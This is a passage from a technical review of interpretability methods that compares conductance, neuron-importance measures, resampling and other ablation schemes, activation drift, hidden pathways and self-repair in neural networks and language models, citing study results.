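Cond_h(x) = Σ_i (x_i − x_i′) ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h)(∂h/∂x_i) dα,

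where F is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The conductances of all the neurons in a layer add up to F(x) − F(x′). Because the line starts at the baseline, it usually crosses the region where the network still responds. If h = 2x and the output is the smaller of h and 1, the slope at x = 1 is zero, but with a baseline of 0 the conductance of h is 1. (The paper prints "max" where this example needs the minimum.)

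On a linear network the two methods agree. In the cancellation example with x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1 and a reference of zero, h₁ contributes 3 and h₂ contributes −2.5, which add up to the output of 0.5. The opposite signs show the cancellation that activation difference misses. But these contributions are for a single input. Over the data, both average to zero, and averaging their absolute values loses the signs. After division by σ_z, the average absolute values are 2.26 and 1.78, which are the marginal activation differences divided by √2.

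Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on GoogLeNet by switching off single filters, each of which produces one feature map. For 100 images, they took the ten highest-ranked filters and measured how far the score of the predicted class fell without each one. The correlation with these drops was 0.79 for conductance, 0.07 for activation alone, and 0.92 for a simpler measure, activation times slope. They argue that the test favours activation times slope because switching off one filter at a time is close to measuring a slope. In another test, they trained small classifiers on a few selected filters. With five filters, accuracy was 68.9% when conductance chose them and 56.9% when activation times slope did. With twenty, the gap was about three points.

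The first test would probably favour activation difference as well, since both change one neuron and leave the rest alone. Agreement with single removals is therefore a limited standard. It measures how well a score predicts the effect of removing one neuron, which can differ a lot from what that neuron does in normal use if the network has cancelling or duplicate neurons.

### Predicting the damage from removing a neuron

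In the revised version of *Shannon observables*, Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025) compared six measures of a neuron's importance with the damage from removing it. They trained ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. In each network, three of the hidden layers had five neurons each, which gave 150 neurons to remove in total. They set each neuron's activation to zero in turn, without changing any weights, and measured the drop in accuracy on test images.

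The paper's own measure is a neuron's *vulnerability*, the share of the layer's information about the correct digit that would be lost without that neuron. Like a conditional activation difference, it measures what a neuron adds when the others are known, but it needs labels. The other five measures were common rules of thumb. The table gives the rank correlation of each measure with the damage, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

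| Measure | First five-neuron layer | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Size of incoming weights | 0.36 | −0.25 | 0.27 |
| Size of outgoing weights | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Standard deviation of activation | 0.40 | −0.25 | 0.20 |
| Average absolute activation | 0.24 | −0.20 | 0.29 |
| Activation times slope of the error | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Only vulnerability had a statistically significant correlation in every layer. Activation difference was not one of the six measures, so its rank is unknown. The weak results for weights and activations are only weak evidence against it, because each covers only part of what activation difference combines.

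Gutknecht and colleagues also prove that damage has two parts when measured by the logarithmic loss, which penalises low probabilities for the correct answer. The first is the information lost with the neuron, which no later layer could restore. The second arises because the later layers still have weights suited to the intact network. Vulnerability measures only the first part, and Gutknecht and colleagues note that the second may be larger.

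For the cancelling pair, using squared error instead of logarithmic loss, fixing h₁ at zero gives an error of 2 if the output still subtracts h₂, but only 0.2 if we refit the output to make the best use of h₂ alone. These errors are exactly half the average squared changes in z under marginal and conditional resampling, respectively. In a linear network, then, marginal resampling corresponds to disabling a neuron and leaving the rest of the network unchanged, while conditional resampling corresponds to disabling it and refitting the rest. The MNIST test disabled neurons without refitting the rest, which gives some reason to expect that marginal scores would have done well.

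Like conditional resampling, vulnerability has difficulty with wide layers. In a network with continuous activations, the other neurons can often determine the whole input, so removing one loses no information. Gutknecht and colleagues avoided this by randomly rounding every activation to one of eight levels, in both training and analysis. With five neurons per layer, this left enough uncertainty for the measure to work. In a network that compresses and reconstructs pictures of faces, with 128 neurons in its narrowest layer, the average vulnerability was zero in every layer, apart from numerical error.

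Training can also change how much single neurons matter. When training other MNIST networks, Gutknecht and colleagues switched off one random neuron of a layer for each example. This lowered the vulnerability and made the networks more robust to the loss of a neuron. Two networks that do the same task could therefore differ considerably in their hidden neurons' scores.

### Grouping neurons by their contributions

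A list with one score per neuron can't show that two neurons matter only together. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with CODEC, a method for finding groups of hidden neurons that contribute to the output together.

Melander and colleagues applied it to ResNet-50, an image classifier. They first used integrated gradients to compute how much each hidden neuron contributed to the score of the network's top class, then added up the contributions within each feature map. Repeating this for 50,000 images produced a table for each layer, with one row per feature map and one column per image. They then trained a *sparse autoencoder* on each table. This is a small network that learns to rebuild each column from a few recurring patterns, which they call modes.

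In every layer, contributions were concentrated in a smaller share of the feature maps than activations were, because many feature maps were active without affecting the answer. Contributions also have signs, so a strongly active feature map can count against the predicted class. In early layers, the feature maps with large positive contributions also had large negative ones at other positions in the image. This link weakened in later layers.

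To test the modes, Melander and colleagues removed the feature maps with the most weight in the modes that best matched a class. Removing 2% of a layer's feature maps for the class "black widow" greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Across all 1,000 classes, disabling a class took fewer removals with modes built from contributions than with modes built from activations. They didn't compare the modes with a ranking by single replacements, so the test doesn't show how much the grouping adds to a score like activation difference.

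The modes might also miss a cancelling pair. In the standard version of CODEC, the weights within a mode can't be negative, so one mode can't combine a positive contribution from h₁ with a negative one from h₂. Melander and colleagues report that this constraint had little effect on how well the autoencoder rebuilt the contributions, so one could drop it when looking for such pairs.

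## Resampled activations in language models

Researchers who study language models often use *resampling ablation*, which replaces an internal activation with the value it takes on a different input chosen at random. This is marginal resampling in a hidden layer. Li and Janson (2024) also call it "marginal" in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, and relate such scores to older work on Sobol' indices and permutation importance.

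It usually differs from activation difference in two ways. The first is how much is replaced at once. Most language models are *transformers*, whose layers contain ordinary neurons and *attention heads*, which move information between words. Each head or neuron adds a vector to a running total, the *residual stream*, which later layers take as input. An ablation often replaces a head's whole output vector instead of one number. This amounts to group resampling, so the numbers within the vector remain consistent with each other, though they may not be consistent with the rest of the network.

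The other difference is that studies of language models mostly measure the change in the model's loss (its prediction error) or in the *logit* of the right answer, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. These changes can be positive or negative, so they can cancel when averaged over inputs. If the changes in a logit follow a Gaussian distribution with a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the average absolute change is 0.41. A head could therefore look unimportant by its average effect but have a substantial activation difference.

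### The argument for resampling

*Causal scrubbing*, a 2022 method for testing explanations of a network, did much to popularize resampling ablation. It resamples the activations that an explanation treats as irrelevant and checks whether the network still performs well. Its developers gave three reasons for resampling these activations instead of setting them to zero (*zero ablation*) or to their average over the data (*mean ablation*).

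First, the component may never produce zero or its mean activation. For example, if a component's activations lie on a ring, their mean is in the empty centre.

The second is that such values can affect performance by luck. Suppose that fixing an irrelevant component at its mean happens to raise a model's predictions. The component will then look useful on data where the model already guesses too high and harmful on data where it guesses too low.

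Third, a constant removes variation that the model may depend on. Suppose a network is trained with dropout, which switches off random components during training, so that a backup takes over whenever one component is off. Setting that component to zero brings in the backup and does almost no damage, which suggests that the component did nothing. Resampling it does real damage, because the network then acts on information from the wrong input.

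The first reason holds for the replaced activation alone, but not for its combination with the others. We can check this with two Gaussian activations that have correlation ρ. The squared Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a pair is, counting in standard deviations and allowing for the correlation. Natural pairs average 2. Resampling one activation raises the average to 2/(1 − ρ²), while mean ablation gives 1/(1 − ρ²). For the cancelling pair of hidden neurons in the previous section, where ρ² is 0.9, these are 20 and 10. By this measure, resampling takes the pair further from the data than mean ablation does. Zero ablation is worse than resampling only if the activation's mean is more than one standard deviation from zero. (A Gaussian favours the mean, since it is densest there. A ring wouldn't.)

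The second reason applies to measures that use correct answers. Activation difference counts a shift in either direction, so with mean ablation it would always give the irrelevant component a positive score. Resampling avoids this only if the network handles the new combinations sensibly.

The third reason is the strongest for activation difference, which is meant to measure how the output responds when an input varies. Replacing a component with a constant instead tests whether the network still works without it.

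### How much damage each replacement does

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared replacement values in two models that predict the next word (OPT 1.3B and Mistral 7B), one that fills in missing words (RoBERTa) and an image classifier (ViT). They ablated randomly chosen neurons in the attention layers. Besides zero and the mean, they tried each neuron's most common value, which they call its peak. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions with half of these neurons ablated.

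| Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1 | 60.1 | 73.0 | 80.3 |
| Peak | 44.5 | 51.3 | 52.6 | 47.7 |
| Mean | 42.4 | 49.7 | 51.1 | 48.7 |
| Zero | 41.8 | 48.0 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Values from random tokens (ViT: random pixels) | 27.5 | 26.1 | 24.8 | 39.3 |

Replacing activations with zero, the mean or the peak did similar damage, as one would expect for neurons whose activations mostly centre on zero. Resampling did far more damage, but the replacement values came from strings of random tokens (words or pieces of words) or from random pixels, which are unlike the data, so this wasn't resampling ablation in the usual sense. Two other versions of resampling, using random characters and text generated by OPT, also did much more damage than the constants.

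Li and Janson used GPT-2 small on a standard test called indirect object identification. In a sentence where Mary and John go to a store and Mary gives an apple to someone, the model should predict "John". The resampled values came from the test's own inputs.

They distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. *Deletion* removes information about the actual input. *Spoofing* inserts false information, which either makes the model respond as if to a different input or conflicts with the remaining activations. To reduce spoofing, they propose *optimal ablation*, which sets the component to whichever constant does the least damage on average. No replacement chosen independently of the input can do better on average, because a random replacement's expected damage is the average of the damage done by the constants it draws from.

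For comparison, they used *counterfactual ablation*, which takes the replacement from the same sentence with different names. The last column below shows the damage from the best constant as a percentage of each method's damage, for the median component.

| Replacement | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Best constant's damage, relative to this method |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
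| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Resampled | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Mean over counterfactual inputs | 0.833 | 31.7% |
| Best constant | 0.907 | 100% |
| Counterfactual | 1 | 88.9% |

Resampling typically did five to six times as much damage as substituting the best constant, and about twice as much as substituting the mean. A linear network with squared error would also give a factor of two, as with the cancelling pair. The mean and resampled rankings agreed almost equally well with the counterfactual ranking. At least on this task, the choice between the mean and resampling affects the size of the scores much more than their agreement with the counterfactual ranking.

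Li and Janson attribute to spoofing any damage beyond what replacing an activation with the best constant would cause. When a linear neuron has independent inputs, resampling one creates no conflict between them, but half the average squared change still counts as spoofing because replacing the input with its mean would do only half the damage. Activation difference is meant to include that half, but including the part that comes from conflicting activations is harder to defend.

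Counterfactual ablation is the closest of these methods to conditional resampling, because a sentence that differs only in its names should produce activations that mostly fit the original. But someone has to design matching inputs for each task, and Li and Janson point out that the replacement can still carry information about the original.

### Drift from natural activations

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that replacing single coordinates must eventually produce an off-distribution point unless the natural activations fill a box with sides parallel to the axes, where the allowed values of each activation don't depend on the others. For example, if the activations fill a disc of radius r, combining the first coordinate of one edge point with the second coordinate of another can give a point √2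 r from the centre.

Grant and colleagues also measured drift in three common kinds of intervention on language models: adding the average difference between two classes of input, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping activations along learned directions. In all three, the altered activations differed more from natural ones than two sets of natural activations differed from each other. Some drift is harmless because later layers ignore it. They call drift *pernicious* when it activates a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network that natural inputs never activate in that context.

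One of their small networks shows what this can do to an activation difference. Four activations feed three units, whose sum is the output s:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The natural activations are (1, 0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which we can treat as equally likely. At these points, s is 0.25, 0.5, 0 and 0 respectively, and u₃ is always zero. Grant and colleagues took the third point and added the difference between the mean of the first two points and the mean of the last two. This raised the output from 0 to 0.5, and the entire increase came from u₃.

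Marginal resampling also activates u₃, a hidden pathway that does nothing on natural data. Replacing h₂ in the first point with 1 gives (1, 1, 1, 0). There s is 2, four times its highest natural value, and u₃ contributes half of that. Over all the replacements, h₂ has a marginal activation difference of 1.357, compared with a conditional score of 0.603. Without u₃, the marginal score would be 1.055. Most of the gap would remain because u₁ and u₂ also respond to combinations that never occur.

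### Whether drift changes conclusions

Hidden pathways in real networks aren't labeled, so Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added known ones to four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The added pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could become active after an intervention. The tasks were to choose "he" or "she" and to match a verb to its subject. If an intervention produced the expected answer only while the added pathway was on, it had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

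Distance from natural activations at the point of intervention, the obvious warning sign, didn't identify these cases. On the pronoun task, two measures of this distance had AUCs between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance. Successes through the planted pathways tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine successes did. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change to the activations was enough to trigger a planted pathway, while the genuine route often needed a larger one to change the answer.

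Their own test forces each neuron later in the network to stay within the range it has on natural inputs with the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. The test's AUC was between 0.82 and 1.00 when the pathways drove individual neurons outside their ranges. On the three larger models, it fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 when all neurons stayed within their ranges and only the combination of their values was unnatural. First moving the activations towards nearby natural ones helped in most of these cases.

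In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions of the standard kinds relied on out-of-range activity, and none did when Liu and Chen replaced the whole residual-stream vector at one word. This is reassuring for whole-vector replacement on these tasks, but it is weaker evidence about single neurons, because resampling them can produce values that are natural individually but not in combination. In the models with planted pathways, the same check caught at most 2.6% of the cases where later neurons' values were unnatural only in combination.

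Drift was a bigger problem when Liu and Chen searched for an intervention that worked. They used *distributed alignment search*, which trains a direction so that swapping activations along it changes the answer. On the pronoun task, when the planted pathways pushed neurons out of range, 81–100% of the successes depended mainly on those pathways. Activation difference involves no search, so its scores don't have this problem. The problem might affect Roxlo and Reece's next step, activation maximisation, which does search and has nothing built in to keep it near real collisions.

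The proposed remedies mostly suit trained interventions. Liu and Chen added a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers. In GPT-2, the penalty cut the share of successes that depended on out-of-range pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they excluded the directions that carried the genuine signal, nearly all the remaining successes still used the planted pathways. Grant and colleagues instead pulled each altered activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended properties. On synthetic data, this reduced a measure of drift from 0.032 to 0.007 without lowering accuracy. They warn that hidden pathways may remain even when drift is reduced.

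Resampling has no trained direction to penalise, but one can draw the replacement from a similar input, as in counterfactual ablation, or use a second model to move the altered activations back towards natural ones. Liu and Chen cite work that uses a diffusion model for this correction. If the correction also changes neighbouring activations, the score no longer measures the effect of one neuron alone. The second model also adds its own errors, as in-filling models do for images.

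### When later components compensate

Drift can make scores too high, but other parts of a network can make them too low by compensating for the change. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, so it isn't just caused by training networks to cope with missing parts.

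Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much later parts of a model make up for the loss of a single head on ordinary text, which is called *self-repair*. They compared the head's *direct effect*, the amount its output adds to the logit of the correct next token, with the fall in that logit after resampling ablation. If a head adds 0.5 but resampling it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up 0.3. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers. It was usually incomplete, and it varied so much from token to token that the model did better without the head on some tokens. Because rises and falls in the logit partly cancel in an average change but not in an average absolute change, activation difference should be somewhat less affected.

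Part of the repair comes from simple rescaling. Before the final step, the model divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to its length. Removing a head's contribution usually shortens the stream, so the division leaves everything else larger. If S′ is the new divisor and D is the change in the head's direct effect, then without any other response

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × D.

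With an original logit of 15, D = −0.5 and S/S′ = 1.02, the logit falls by 0.21. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as rough. For one head in a small model, the ratio S/S′ exceeded 1 on 91% of selected tokens under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. They therefore recommend avoiding zero ablation or keeping S fixed. They caution that some self-repair may be a side effect of activations that no input could produce.

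Another part of self-repair comes from components that normally oppose the one removed. In GPT-2 small, three *name-mover heads* copy the correct name to the output. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair after their removal to two heads that usually oppose them. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such *counterweights* account for compensation in general. In four models that judged statements true or false, they gradually varied the activation of one or two important neurons instead of removing them. Of 81 later components, 68 responded roughly in proportion, and 52 of those opposed the important neurons. This opposition was already present in the intact models, so no component had to switch on to provide it. The share of counterweights isn't representative, because they selected components whose output favoured or suppressed words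 for truth and falsity.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) gives evidence that counterweights aren't the whole explanation. As ten retrieval heads were removed from Pythia-410M one by one, suppression fell almost to zero, but the contribution of separate backup heads grew. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected later heads didn't reproduce this growth.

A counterweight can reduce the activation difference of the neuron it offsets. Let c and e be independent Gaussian activations with variance 1, let a later neuron compute r = −0.7c, and let the output be z = c + r + e. Both c and e contribute directly with a weight of 1, but resampling c also changes r, so the output moves by only 0.3 times the change in c.

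| Resampled | Activation difference |
|---|---|
| c, with r recomputed | 0.324 |
| c, with r fixed | 1.081 |
| r alone | 0.757 |
| e | 1.081 |

The counterweight scores more than twice as high as the neuron it opposes. The second row also describes the case where c and r are in the same layer, because resampling one then leaves the other unchanged. That is why the cancelling neurons in the previous section scored too high to represent their joint contribution, while c's score of 0.324 here is too low to represent its direct contribution. That score is still the correct total effect of c on z.

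### Replacing components together

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that a head's importance can also depend on which input the rest of the model receives. They paired each name-prediction prompt with one that used unrelated names. When they ran GPT-2 small on the original prompt but gave the most important name-mover head its activation from the altered prompt, the model's preference for the right name fell by 0.294 logits. When they ran the model on the altered prompt but gave the head its activation from the original, the preference rose by 2.575 logits. The head ranked twelfth by the first measure and first by the second.

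The gap between the two is an *interaction*, which is zero if the effects of the head and the rest of the model are additive. It grew as the replacement moved further from the original activation. When the two prompts differed only in whether a noun was singular or plural, the rankings had a correlation of 0.996. For name prediction with unrelated names, the correlation was 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

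Activation difference avoids this ambiguity. The original and the replacement both come from the same data, so every pair of inputs is equally likely to occur in either order. Averaging absolute changes over all pairs therefore gives the same result for both measures, and there is no need to choose a direction. The interaction still affects the score.

Even without interactions, single scores can overstate joint effects, as they did for the cancelling pair.

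Backups pose the opposite problem, because removing several components together can do more damage than their individual scores suggest. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that removing all three name-mover heads lowered GPT-2 small's preference for the right name, initially 2.57 logits, by only 0.28. Removing them together with eight known backup heads did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

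Gong and colleagues look for backup heads by removing a chosen set of heads and ranking the remaining heads by how much their effect grows compared with the intact model. When the chosen set was the name-movers, the ranking identified the eight backups with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave an AUC of about 0.40, so the growth depended on which heads were removed.

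The label "backup" may not fit all eight heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of them had about the same effect whether or not the name-movers were present. The effect of another, L10H2, rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name-movers were gone.

The same two-stage scoring would work with activation difference. In the stop networks, one could resample L5N4, the top-scoring neuron in its layer, in every run. One could then resample each of the other fifteen neurons in turn, using the same collision that supplied L5N4's new value, and measure how much further the output moves. A neuron that scored low by itself but high in this test would be a candidate backup that the original ranking would have missed.
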